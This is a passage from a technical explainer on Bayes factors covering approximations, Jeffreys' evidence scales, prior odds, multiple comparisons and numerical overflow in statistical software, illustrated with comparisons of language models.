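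The ratio makes the effect of a very wide prior easier to see. With an *r* of 100, the prior density at zero is 0.0032 because the prior is spread over such a wide range. The posterior density there is 0.09, not much lower than with the earlier prior, because the data largely determine it. A d of zero is therefore 29 times as plausible after seeing the data as before, even though the d estimated from the data is about 0.5.

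*How to quantify support for and against the null hypothesis* (2009) uses this ratio for a version of the JZS test that draws random samples from the posterior. This method works for a wider range of problems than the formula for t. For instance, an analyst could add effects for items or topics to a comparison of two models and still estimate the density at zero.

### Approximations from published results

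Other methods avoid the integral. The best known uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score for statistical models that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. Faulkenberry (2025), in *Closed-form approximations of the two-sample Pearson Bayes factor*, gives a version that needs only t, the degrees of freedom and the total number of observations *n*:

$$BF_{10} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{t^2}{\nu}\right)^{n}}$$

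Faulkenberry considers this of limited use in small samples, and prefers the Pearson Bayes factor, which uses a different prior that makes the integral solvable by hand. The simplest of the paper's approximations to it is

$$BF_{10} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\nu}\left(1+\frac{t^2}{\nu}\right)^{\nu-1}}$$

Velidi and colleagues need even less information. When a test concerns a single difference, their method takes the p-value, converts it to the z statistic that would give the same p-value, and calculates

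$$BF_{01} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2n}\,z^2\right)$$

Here are the results for the running example:

| Method | Inputs | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| JZS, *r* = 0.707 | t and both sample sizes | 3.2 |
| BIC approximation | t, ν and *n* | 2.2 |
| Velidi and colleagues | p and *n* | 2.0 |
| Pearson Bayes factor | t and ν | 1.6 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the priors, not from approximation error. The method of Velidi and colleagues corresponds to a prior with as much information as one observation, and the BIC is closely related to it. The prior behind the Pearson Bayes factor changes with the sample size. Readers therefore need to know which prior was used to interpret a result such as "BF10 = 2", even if the paper also reports the t statistic.

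### Why doubling the factor is only an approximation

Researchers sometimes predict the direction of a difference, for example that a new version of a model will beat the old one. H1 can then allow only positive values of δ. The Bayes factor for this one-sided hypothesis, written BF+0, is related to the two-sided one by

$$BF_{+0} = 2\times p(\delta>0\mid\text{data},H_1)\times BF_{10}$$

The 2 appears because the symmetric prior puts only half its weight on positive values. Doubling BF10 is correct only if the data leave no doubt about the direction; otherwise, the result is too large.

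In *Using the ‘BayesFactor’ package, version 0.9.2+*, the manual for an R package, Morey (2026) analyzes a well-known set of sleep data. The two-sided Bayes factor is 17.3. The one-sided factor is 34.4 in the direction of the observed difference and 0.101 in the other. The larger one-sided factor is 1.994 times the two-sided factor, so the posterior probability of that direction is 99.7%. In the running example, doubling the two-sided factor gives 6.5, and the correct one-sided factor is about 6.4.

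The error is larger when the evidence is weaker. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) had six language models judge moral dilemmas in nine languages. One prediction was that the judgments would differ more between languages when a scenario left it unclear whether institutions were failing than when it said so openly. A paired test on 15 pairs of scenarios gave a t of 1.44. Powdthavee doubled the two-sided Bayes factors to get directional ones, and reports a BF+0 of 1.24 for this test.

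The two-sided factor was therefore 0.62, which slightly favours no difference, and doubling it moved the result above 1. Given these data and H1, the probability that the difference has the predicted sign is about 90%, so the correct one-sided factor is about 1.1. None of these values is far enough from 1 to support a conclusion, but the example shows that the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided hypothesis can change the factor more than the error from doubling does.

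An analyst can use a one-sided hypothesis only if they chose it before seeing the data. If they chose the direction after seeing which of two models was ahead on a leaderboard, the two-sided Bayes factor is the right one, because the prior should put some probability on both directions.

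## How should a Bayes factor be read on Jeffreys' scale?

In the running example with 50 scores per model, the default Bayes factor is 3.2. Papers often interpret such numbers with an evidence scale, a table that attaches a word to each range of the Bayes factor. Most of these scales go back to Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician. In *Theory of Probability* (third edition, 1961), he sorts results into grades separated by half-powers of ten: √10 (about 3.2), 10, 10√10 (about 32) and 100.

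Researchers also use two later versions of the scale, one from a 1995 review by Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery and the other from a 2013 textbook on cognitive modelling by Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers.

| Bayes factor | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Lee and Wagenmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | Not worth more than a bare mention | Anecdotal (up to 3) |
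| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate (from 3) |
| 10 to 32 | Strong | Strong | Strong (up to 30) |
| 32 to 100 | Very strong | Strong | Very strong (from 30) |
| Above 100 | Decisive | Decisive | Extreme |

The same grades apply to evidence for no difference, so a BF10 of 1/12 is strong evidence for the null hypothesis. The running example's Bayes factor of 3.2 only just counts as substantial. With a prior scale of 1 instead of 0.707, it drops to 2.7, which is in the lowest grade.

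Kass and Raftery also proposed a second scale, based on twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, which makes it comparable with some older test statistics. Its boundaries are factors of 3, 20 and 150, and its upper three grades are "positive", "strong" and "very strong". The word for a given factor therefore depends on the scale:

| Scale | Factor of 12 | Factor of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | Strong | Decisive |
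| Kass and Raftery, first scale | Strong | Decisive |
| Kass and Raftery, second scale | Positive | Strong |
| Lee and Wagenmakers | Strong | Extreme |
| A 2025 astronomy paper | Moderate | Moderate |

The last row comes from *Multi-wavelength analysis of the progenitor of GRB 230307A via Bayesian model comparison* (2025), which investigates the origin of a gamma-ray burst. The paper calls its table "Jeffreys' scale", but the boundaries are where the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor equals 2 and 5, or Bayes factors of about 7 and 148. A Bayes factor of 120, which Jeffreys would have called decisive, is only moderate in that table. A paper that uses labels should therefore print the boundaries as well as name the scale.

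### Why half-powers of ten?

Jeffreys argued that nobody needs to know a Bayes factor very accurately, because it is a way to grade how decisive the evidence is, not a physical quantity. He thought it makes no practical difference whether the odds against a hypothesis are 10⁴ to 1 or 10¹⁰ to 1, which explains why the grades stop at 100.

It also makes sense to treat equal ratios as equal steps, because Bayes factors multiply. If one batch of data gives a factor of √10 and a second batch, analysed in light of the first, gives another √10, the combined factor is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the steps add. The usual unit is the deciban. Ten decibans make a factor of 10, and each of Jeffreys' middle grades is 5 decibans wide. The statistician I. J. Good suggested that one deciban, a factor of about 1.26, is roughly the smallest change in belief that people notice.

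*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses decibans to measure how far evidence shifts language models' confidence in scientific hypotheses. After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 without its thinking mode had moved 4.37 decibans towards the truth and Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39. These are factors of 2.7 and 1.4, so both fall in Jeffreys' lowest grade, and reporting only the grade would hide that Qwen3 moved about three times as far in decibans.

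Jeffreys thought that users of p-values treated the 5% level much as he treated a Bayes factor of √10, and the 1% level much as he treated a factor of 10. But with the default prior and 50 scores per model, a p-value of 0.05 from an unpaired test corresponds to a factor of only about 1.2, and a p-value of 0.01 to about 4.3. With more scores, the same p-values correspond to even lower factors.

### Strong evidence for an improbable hypothesis

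A label on Jeffreys' scale describes how much the data should change the odds, but the probability of a difference also depends on the prior odds. For example, a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of a difference is strong evidence. If the prior odds of a difference were 1 to 100, the posterior odds are 20 to 100, so the probability of a difference is still only 20/120, or about 17%.

| Prior odds of a difference | Probability after a factor of 20 | Probability after a factor of 120 |
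|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 to 10 | 67% | 92% |
| 1 to 100 | 17% | 55% |

A threshold of 20 is appealing partly because, with even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 20 leaves the rival hypothesis a probability just below 5%, as the first row shows. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) use this threshold to compare explanations of political events in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*.

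Prior odds are needed to interpret p-values as well as Bayes factors. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) traces this point to Browner and Newman, who argued in 1987 that researchers must estimate how probable a hypothesis was before the study when interpreting a p-value.

### Testing every pair among a dozen models

Suppose an analyst compares all 66 pairs of 12 models and thinks there is a 50% chance that all 12 are equally good. If the comparisons were independent, the prior probability of no difference would need to be about 99% for each pair, because 0.99 to the power of 66 is about 0.5. The prior odds of a difference would then be about 1 to 95 for each pair, and a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of a difference would again raise its probability to only 17%.

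The comparisons aren't independent, though. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, so 11 equalities are enough to make all 12 models equal. Sharing the 50% among 11 comparisons instead of 66 gives prior odds of a difference of about 1 to 15, and a Bayes factor of 20 then raises the probability of a difference to 57%. That is much higher than 17%, but still far below what most readers would expect from "strong evidence".

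*A tutorial on testing hypotheses using the Bayes factor* (2019) is more relaxed, listing as an advantage of Bayes factors that researchers can evaluate several hypotheses without worrying about how to correct for multiple testing. The Bayes factor for A against B does stay the same when someone adds a thirteenth model. But the adjustment belongs in the prior odds, so readers have to make it themselves when a paper reports only Bayes factors.

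Ignoring multiple comparisons is also less dangerous with Bayes factors than with p-values. With 50 scores per model and the default prior, two equal models produce a Bayes factor of 20 or more in about one unpaired comparison in 600. If all 12 models were equal, the 66 comparisons would yield 0.1 such false alarms on average, compared with 3.3 at a p-value threshold of 0.05.

The appropriate prior odds of a difference depend on the models. Low odds are reasonable for 12 versions of one prompt, most of which probably make no difference, but make little sense for models from different companies. On the leaderboard that Petrova and Burden describe, 216 of 276 pairs differed significantly. If the prior odds for a similar comparison were based on those figures (216 to 60, or 3.6 to 1), a Bayes factor of 20 would raise the probability of a difference to 99%.

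### How often does a threshold give the right answer?

*Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) calls evidence "correct" if it passes a threshold for the true hypothesis, "misleading" if it passes the threshold for the false one, and "undetermined" if it passes neither.

In small studies, undetermined results can be the main problem. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) simulated 500 experiments in which 15 people responded twice under each of two conditions. About half of the experiments had no true effect. With a threshold of 10 in either direction, the results were:

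| Truth | Strong evidence for the truth | No strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 13% | 87% |
| An effect | 48% | 52% |

The rates depend on the size of the effects and the amount of data, so they don't apply to other designs. They show that a study can be much better at finding differences than at confirming that there are none.

Repeating a study can also change its label. *Workflow Techniques* simulated 50 repeats of a real reading-time experiment, which had a Bayes factor of 6.7, using a statistical model of its data. The repeats' Bayes factors ranged from below 1/3 (moderate evidence for no effect) to above 10 (strong evidence for an effect).

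The Bayes factor in the running example is no more stable. If the true d is 0.5 and each model has 50 scores, the middle 95% of default Bayes factors from repeated comparisons would range from about 0.2 to more than 1,000. On Jeffreys' scale, that range runs from substantial evidence against a difference to decisive evidence for one.

Software can also calculate Bayes factors inaccurately. The JZS factor is easy to calculate accurately, but analyses that also allow for variation between people and items usually need approximations based on random samples. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (Schad and Modrák, 2024) tested one such method, bridge sampling, on three experimental designs common in psychology.

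In each run, they picked a hypothesis at random, simulated data from it and calculated the posterior probability of an effect. They did 200 runs for most of the effects they tested. If the calculations are right, the average posterior probability should equal the prior probability. The software issued warnings in 20%, 3% and 37% of runs in the three designs. In runs without a warning, the Bayes factors were largely accurate.

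Bayes factors that came with a warning were noisy and often biased. In the third design, they overstated the evidence for an effect when 80% of the prior probability was on the null hypothesis, and understated it when 20% was. Taking four times as many random samples only reduced the share of runs with warnings from 37% to 32.5%. Schad and Modrák conclude that researchers shouldn't trust a Bayes factor that comes with a warning. Their study tested the accuracy of the calculation, so it doesn't include error rates for decisions. Even an exact Bayes factor can vary as much between repeats as the ones above.

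### What researchers get wrong

*On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor* (Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro, 2022) reviewed 73 articles that used Bayes factors. *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research* (Tendeiro et al., 2024) expanded the sample to 167 articles and found at least one questionable practice in 89% of them and at least two in 62%.

| Practice | 73 articles | 167 articles |
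|---|---|---|
| Presenting the factor as absolute evidence for one hypothesis | 60% | 62% |
| Concluding outright that there is, or isn't, an effect | 56% | 35% |
| Interpreting the factor as posterior odds | 18% | 20% |
| Treating inconclusive evidence as evidence of no effect | 22% | Below 10% |
| Treating the factor as the size of an effect | 12% | 4% |

These practices vary in seriousness, so the 89% doesn't mean that nearly all the articles reached wrong conclusions. The third row is the mistake of reading "strong evidence" as "probably true". One article said a Bayes factor of 10 means that H1 is ten times more likely to be true than H0, without mentioning prior odds.

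### The scales applied to AI systems

*Models of reference production* (Same, Chen and van Deemter, 2023) compared seven models that decide whether a text should refer to something by name, pronoun or description. Five were older machine-learning systems, and two were fine-tuned versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. On newspaper articles, BERT and RoBERTa got 81% and 83% right, while the others got 64% to 69%. The paper found strong evidence, by Kass and Raftery's labels, that the two groups differed.

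On one set of Wikipedia texts, the best model scored 71.7% and the worst 66.9%, with a Bayes factor of 1.4. A factor of 1.4 means that the data barely distinguish the two hypotheses. Same and colleagues reasonably report no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't follow that the models have more or less the same accuracy distributions, as they also claim. If the 1,038 test items are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points, so the true gap could easily be large enough to matter.

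A more recent example is *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026), in which nine design students prompted an AI image generator with text, with sketches, or with sketches plus short tags. The paper reports natural logarithms of Bayes factors, and its table of labels has boundaries at factors of 3, 10, 30 and 100, which are logarithms of 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6. The text describes results of −2.40 and −2.81 as moderate evidence, but these are factors of 11 and 17 in the negative direction, which count as strong evidence according to the paper's own table. This mistake is easy to make because few readers know offhand that a logarithm of 2.40 corresponds to a factor of 11.

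The choice of hypotheses matters more than the slip. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues compare the hypothesis that one method is better with the hypothesis that it is worse, and neither allows for no difference. When the prior gives both directions equal probability, this Bayes factor is the posterior probability of one direction divided by that of the other. A 95% posterior probability that sketching made it harder to express an idea therefore gives a factor of about 20, or "strong evidence".

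The same kind of factor for the running example is about 100, on the border between "very strong" and "extreme". For the same data, the factor against the hypothesis of no difference is 3.2, which is only "moderate". So a label means little unless the reader knows which two hypotheses the factor compares.

### Are the labels worth keeping?

Labels give readers who rarely see Bayes factors a rough sense of which values are large. The lowest grade may be the most useful, because it discourages researchers from overinterpreting a factor of 2. Coarse grades also suit Bayes factors because they depend on a somewhat arbitrary prior, although the running example shows that a modest change of prior can still move a result into another grade.

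Tendeiro et al. call such labels "alien to the Bayes factor" because the boundaries are arbitrary and grouping results loses information. Factors of 11 and 29 are both "strong", for example, although one is more than twice the other. They also think that "moderate" evidence should mean different things in different fields. They recommend always reporting the number and explaining any label in the context of the study. Relying on labels alone was one of the rarer practices in their survey, found in under 10% of articles, so labels seem a smaller problem in practice than confusion about prior odds, and a label next to the number probably does little harm.

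An analyst who needs to make a decision can choose a threshold for that decision instead of taking one from a scale. *Workflow Techniques* recommends assigning a value to each possible outcome, such as a false discovery or a missed effect, and using simulations to find the best threshold. *Informed Bayesian survival analysis* (2021) sets thresholds for detecting a treatment effect so that 5% of results are false positives and 10% are false negatives.

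Thresholds based on fixed error rates can differ greatly from Jeffreys' grades. In an unpaired comparison with the default prior, a 5% false-positive rate requires a Bayes factor threshold of about 1.2 with 50 scores per model and about 0.15 with 5,000. With the larger sample, an analyst would sometimes declare a difference when the data were more than six times as probable under the hypothesis of no difference. Avoiding this requires letting the false-positive rate fall as the sample grows.

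## Why do Bayes factors become enormous or infinite?

With 50 scores per model, the running example has a default Bayes factor of 3.2. With 500 scores per model and the same means and standard deviations, the factor is about 7 × 10¹¹, and with 5,000 it is about 7 × 10¹²⁹. With 50,000 it would be around 10¹³¹⁴. Most software can't store a number that large, so it prints inf.

A Bayes factor reported as inf may be finite but too large for the software to store, in which case it can be calculated using logarithms. Software can also report inf because a random sampler drew no values near zero, because neither model's scores varied, or because the data are impossible under the null hypothesis. The evidence can therefore range from a Bayes factor of a few hundred to a logical refutation of the null hypothesis.

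### Why more scores add more zeros

The growth comes from the denominator of the JZS formula:

$$\left(1+\frac{t^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

For two models with *n* scores each, t² = *n*d²/2 and ν = 2*n* − 2, so t²/ν is close to d²/4 and the exponent is close to −*n*. Each extra score per model therefore divides the denominator by about 1 + d²/4, which is 1.0625 in the running example.

The numerator also shrinks, but much more slowly. In large samples it is approximately

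$$\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{N}}\;p(d)$$

where *N* is *n*/2 and p(d) is the height of the Cauchy prior at the observed d. The prior spreads its weight over all possible differences, and only a slice about as wide as the standard error of d fits the data well. That slice narrows in proportion to 1/√*n*.

| Scores per model | Numerator | Denominator | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.047 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 0.048 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
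| 5,000 | 0.015 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³² | 7 × 10¹²⁹ |
| 50,000 | 0.0048 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹³¹⁴ |

Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln BF_{10} \approx n\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{d^2}{4}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n + c$$

where *c* depends on d and the prior scale but not on *n*. At a d of 0.5, every 38 extra scores per model add roughly one zero to the factor. At a d of 0.2 it takes about 230, and at a d of 2 only three or four.

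The BIC approximation grows in the same way. In the running example, the JZS factor is about 1.5 times the BIC approximation at both 50 and 5,000 scores per model.

The prior scale *r* affects only *c*, so it matters less as the number of scores grows. Raising *r* from 0.707 to 100 reverses the conclusion with 50 scores per model, but with 5,000 it only lowers the factor from about 10¹³⁰ to 10¹²⁸.

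Evidence for a true null grows far more slowly. If two models had exactly the same average score, the default Bayes factor would need about 25,000 scores per model to favour the null by 100 to 1. If the Bayes factor from a default t-test overflows, it therefore always favours a difference.

Since the logarithm of the factor is roughly proportional to *n*, small changes in d change the factor enormously in large samples. If the true d is 0.5 and each model has 500 scores, the middle 95% of factors from repeated comparisons would run from about 10⁶ to 10¹⁹. In the forum thread *Simulating Bayes Factors*, a user simulated 10,000 experiments of this size with a medium effect, and thought the effect sizes looked sensible but the range of Bayes factors was absurd. The statistician Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied that such variation is normal, because a large factor depends on the far tail of the posterior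 distribution. Like Jeffreys, he thought the exact size of such a factor hardly matters.

### The largest number that software can store

Most statistical software uses double precision, a number format with about 16 significant digits and a maximum of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. The natural logarithm of that maximum is 709.78. Solving the growth formula for this value gives the sample size at which an unpaired comparison overflows:

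| Cohen's d | Scores per model at overflow |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72,000 |
| 0.5 | 11,800 |
| 0.8 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1,030 |
| 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 220 |

Some benchmarks are large enough for ordinary differences between models to make the Bayes factor overflow. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, this happens in an unpaired test once d passes about 0.46, for instance when one model gets 60% right and the other 81%. Pairing the scores reduces the number of items needed for overflow. In the running example, if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.8, that number would fall from 11,800 to about 2,900 shared items.

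Dwivedi and Soni report a d of 10.98 for 200 news articles. In an unpaired test, this would give a Bayes factor of about 10²⁹⁵, and nine more articles would make it overflow. But the true d is probably about 0.8, which would give a factor of only a few times 10¹¹. If so, a mistake in the standard deviation inflated the factor by more than 280 orders of magnitude. Both factors are far above 100, the threshold for "decisive" evidence on Jeffreys' scale, so the label wouldn't reveal the mistake.

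Sometimes software can calculate the factor but not store it. sherloconan, the author of a worked example on the R site RPubs, simulated two groups of 1,000 scores whose true means were 2.5 standard deviations apart. R's BayesFactor package printed a factor of 1.23 × 10⁴²⁰, but extracting the value for further use gave Inf. (A d of exactly 2.5 would give about 10⁴⁰⁶. The simulated groups probably had a d of about 2.57, and that small difference accounts for the other 14 zeros.)

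Taking a logarithm after the overflow doesn't help, because the logarithm of infinity is infinity. The forum thread *Question about large logBF values in JASP* describes such a case, in which the R package bayestestR gave a user a log Bayes factor of Inf. JASP, a free statistics program, gave about 7,000 for the user's data, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 10³⁰⁴⁰. Wagenmakers suspected that some packages do the whole calculation in logarithms and convert the result only at the end.

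### How Pingouin arrives at inf

An older version of the Python package Pingouin shows how an overflow happens. Its t-test function computes the numerator of the JZS formula by numerical integration. It then computes the denominator, divides it by the numerator and takes the reciprocal, all without logarithms.

In the running example, the reciprocal becomes too large to store at about 11,800 scores per model. From about 12,300 scores, the denominator is smaller than the smallest positive number in double precision (about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴), so the computer rounds it to zero. The last step then divides 1 by 0, and NumPy, the numerical library that Pingouin uses, returns inf. NumPy normally warns about division by zero, but the function turns that warning off.

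The order of the steps can also cause overflow. An R function in sherloconan's document calculates the reciprocal of the denominator first, and that reciprocal overflows at about 11,700 scores per model. The Bayes factor at that point is only about 10³⁰⁶, which double precision can still hold.

This function probably still overflows in the current version of Pingouin. The latest numbered release in Pingouin's *What's new* is 0.7.0, from September 2026, and the release notes list many corrections but none to how the function handles very large factors. The documentation for version 0.6 still gives the same formula and shows the function returning the raw factor.

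The remedy is simple because only the denominator becomes extremely small. The numerator is still 0.0048 with 50,000 scores per model, so a program can calculate it as usual and add its logarithm:

$$\ln BF_{10} = \frac{\nu+1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{t^2}{\nu}\right)+\ln(\text{numerator})$$

For 50,000 scores per model this gives 3,026. Dividing by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, gives 1,314, the exponent in the table above.

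Even a finite Bayes factor can be badly wrong because of rounding error. According to its release notes, Pingouin 0.6.1 fixed a function that had returned "arbitrarily large incorrect Bayes Factors" in one-sided tests of strongly negative correlations. The old code could subtract two huge, nearly equal numbers. If both are around 10³⁰, 16 digits of precision leave a rounding error of around 10¹⁴, even if the correct difference is close to zero.

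A p-value provides a rough check on an enormous factor. Faulkenberry (2020), in *The Pearson Bayes factor*, cites an upper bound that holds for a reasonable class of priors:

$$BF_{10} \le \frac{1}{-e\,p\,\ln p}$$

With 5,000 scores per model, p is about 7 × 10⁻¹³⁴ and the upper bound on the Bayes factor is about 1.6 × 10¹³⁰. The default Bayes factor of 7 × 10¹²⁹ is a little under half the bound, as required. In Faulkenberry's example with 18 measurements, the BIC approximation gives a Bayes factor of 23, which exceeds the bound of 11 and therefore overstates the evidence.

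### No random draws at the null

Some programs estimate Bayes factors by drawing random samples from the posterior distribution. If none of the samples is consistent with the null hypothesis, the estimate is infinite, even though the true factor may be fairly modest.

*Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2025) combines 20 studies of whether students learn more from instructors they rate highly. The pooled correlation was 0.36, and JASP reported the Bayes factor for an effect as ∞, with a note that values above 100 may be unstable.

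JASP's sampler for this analysis moves back and forth between a model with an effect and a null model without one. If the two models are equally probable before seeing the data, the Bayes factor is the number of draws from the first divided by the number from the second. With 10,000 draws, 20 from the null model give a Bayes factor of 499, 10 give 999, and 0 give infinity. Bartoš and Wagenmakers point out that posterior probabilities of 0.998 and 0.999 are practically the same, although the second Bayes factor is about twice the first.

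A sample with no draws from the null model still gives a lower bound on the Bayes factor. If none of 10,000 independent draws come from the null, we can be 95% confident that its posterior probability is below about 0.03%, so the Bayes factor is above roughly 3,300. Successive draws are usually correlated, so the calculation should use the effective sample size instead of 10,000.

The Python package rwskit estimates the Savage–Dickey ratio from posterior draws. It first checks whether all the draws for the difference lie on one side of zero, and returns inf if they do. According to the documentation, this is extreme support for a difference "but probably not infinite support".

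The function can return inf even when the support is not extreme. Suppose two models have 50 scores each and t is 4. With the package's default prior scale of 1, the JZS Bayes factor is about 170. The posterior probability that the difference has the opposite sign is about 1 in 10,000, so about two thirds of the time, 4,000 independent draws would all fall on the same side of zero and the function would return inf.

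Rounding can produce infinite factors in a similar way. In *BF = Inf How is this possible?*, a JASP user asks how the Bayes factor for an effect can be infinite when the null must have at least a tiny posterior probability. Wagenmakers answers that the combined probability of the models without the effect was too close to zero for the computer to represent. If a program calculates the null's probability by subtracting the alternative's from 1, this happens at much smaller factors. The largest double-precision number below 1 is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, so any factor above roughly 10¹⁶ can become infinite.

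JASP can also give an infinite or undefined factor when the user fits only the model with an effect, because there is no other model to compare it with. That model has a probability of 1 both before and after the data are considered. Bartoš and Wagenmakers advise readers to ignore the table of tests in that case.

### Scores with no spread

Suppose three training runs of one method all score 0.70 and three runs of another all score 0.60. The pooled standard deviation is zero, so t is infinite. Jeffreys wanted the Bayes factor to be infinite too. If the scores are continuous measurements with normally distributed noise, perfect agreement within each group means there is no noise, so the gap must be real. Gronau, Ly and Wagenmakers (2017) call this requirement information consistency in *Informed Bayesian T-Tests*.

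Some priors don't meet it. If δ has a normal prior with variance *gr*², the Bayes factor for two different means with no spread is

$$BF_{10} = (1+Ngr^2)^{\nu/2}$$

With three runs per method, *N* is 1.5 and ν is 4. If *gr*² is 0.5, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1.75², or about 3.1. An analyst with this prior could never find more than "moderate" evidence, no matter how large the gap between the methods is or how closely the runs agree.

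Mulder, Berger and colleagues (2017) study this problem in *On the Ubiquity of Information Inconsistency for Conjugate Priors*. For a test on a single set of *n* differences, with a normal prior whose variance is 1, the Bayes factor's limit is 36 for five independent differences, 512 for seven and about 48,500 for ten. They consider the limit harmless in practice for more than six independent observations, but it is much lower when observations are strongly correlated, falling to 23 for ten that are almost perfectly correlated.

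The JZS prior avoids the limit by averaging over *g*. The distribution of *g* has such a heavy tail that the average of (1 + *Ngr*²)^(ν/2) is infinite when ν is at least 1, which requires only three scores in total. With one score per model, ν is 0 and the formula gives exactly 1 for every *g*. Jeffreys also wanted this result, because H1 has three unknowns (the overall mean, the standard deviation and δ) and two scores can't provide evidence either way.

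Gronau and colleagues generalize the Cauchy prior, a t distribution with one degree of freedom, to a family of t-shaped priors that researchers can centre on the effect they expect. A prior with three degrees of freedom has thinner tails than the Cauchy and gives an infinite Bayes factor only when ν is at least 3.

Scores with very little spread don't always give an enormous Bayes factor. With three runs per method and a d of 10, the default Bayes factor is only about 60, because three runs can agree closely by luck.

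When t isn't finite, the Pingouin function returns NaN ("not a number") instead of inf. This departs from Jeffreys' requirement but may be more useful, because it prompts the analyst to check why the scores didn't vary. A language model at temperature 0 may have repeated one answer, in which case the scores aren't independent observations. The result can also depend on rounding. Subtracting a slightly rounded mean from 50 identical scores can leave a standard deviation of about 10⁻¹⁶ instead of zero, so t is finite and the function returns inf.

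The argument for an infinite factor also assumes continuous scores, which agree exactly only if there is no noise. Pass/fail scores often agree exactly. If A passes all 50 items and B fails all 50, the t-test gives an infinite factor. A test for proportions gives a factor of about 4 × 10²⁷, using a uniform prior on a shared pass rate under H0 and on two separate pass rates under H1. This is overwhelming but finite, and would be larger with more items.

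### A null hypothesis that rules out the data

The Bayes factor for H1 over H0 is infinite when the observed data include an event that is possible under H1 but has zero probability under H0. For example, a single harmful answer disproves the hypothesis that a model never gives harmful answers.

Language models sometimes produce infinite likelihood ratios by estimating a probability as exactly zero. In the hospital experiment by Vitali and Banaji, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in 99% to 100% of trials. With that estimate, evidence that someone had performed surgery gave an infinite likelihood ratio in favour of that person being a doctor. If the estimates had been 0.1% for nurses and 50% for doctors, the ratio would have been 500.

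An infinite Bayes factor of this kind is reliable only if the observed result really is impossible under the rejected hypothesis. Suppose an automated grader flags one harmful answer among 5,000. If the grader never makes mistakes, the hypothesis that the model never gives harmful answers is false. But if the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, we would expect about five flags even under that hypothesis, so one flag is no evidence of harm. Pingouin's function for testing a proportion accepts only null values strictly between 0 and 1, so it can't produce an infinite factor of this kind.

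### Reporting factors on a log scale

A paper that reports "BF10 = ∞" should say why, because the useful information to report depends on the cause:

| Cause | What to report |
|---|---|
| Overflow, or a denominator rounded to zero | log10 BF10, calculated in logarithms from the start |
| No random draws at the null | A lower bound and the effective sample size |
| No spread in the scores | The scores themselves, how they arose, and a Bayes factor suited to that kind of score |
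| An event that is impossible under H0 | The event, and how certain it is that it occurred |
| Only one hypothesis in the analysis | No Bayes factor |

On the log10 scale, the factor for 5,000 scores per model is 129.8, which fits in a table. Zero means that the data favour neither hypothesis, and negative values mean that they favour the null. *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora* (2026) calculates one factor for a real effect without publication bias and another for no effect without publication bias, then reports the log10 of the larger one as its main result. If even that value is near zero, the paper advises against reading it as support for either conclusion.

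Authors also need to state the base of the logarithm, since the logarithm of a Bayes factor of 100 is 2 in base 10 but 4.6 in the natural logarithms that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues use. Base 10 is easier to read because the whole-number part gives the power of ten.

Raw Bayes factors should never be averaged across benchmarks or simulated experiments. In his forum reply, Wagenmakers gives the example of two data sets with factors of 3 and 1/3, which together favour neither hypothesis. Their average is 1.67, whereas averaging their logarithms gives 0, which corresponds to a factor of 1. Large factors distort the average far more. If nine comparisons have a factor of 3.2 and a tenth has 7 × 10¹¹, the raw average is 7 × 10¹⁰, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a factor of about 44.

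The average of the logarithms of the Bayes factors describes a typical comparison. Measuring the combined strength of the evidence requires a joint analysis of the data. If any Bayes factor is infinite, the average is infinite on both the raw and logarithmic scales, so the analyst has to recalculate that factor in logarithms first or use the median.

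## Does an enormous Bayes factor show a difference that matters?

An enormous Bayes factor can come from a trivial difference, and a large difference can leave the Bayes factor close to 1. Here are two comparisons with the default unpaired test:

| Cohen's d | Scores per model | BF10 | 95% confidence interval for d | Chance that a random score from A beats one from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.04 to 0.06 | 51% |
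| 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 2.1 | 71% |

The first result is "decisive" on Jeffreys' scale, but with a standard deviation of 0.20 the gap is only 0.01. The second d is "large" by Cohen's standard, but five scores per model are too few to show whether there is any difference.

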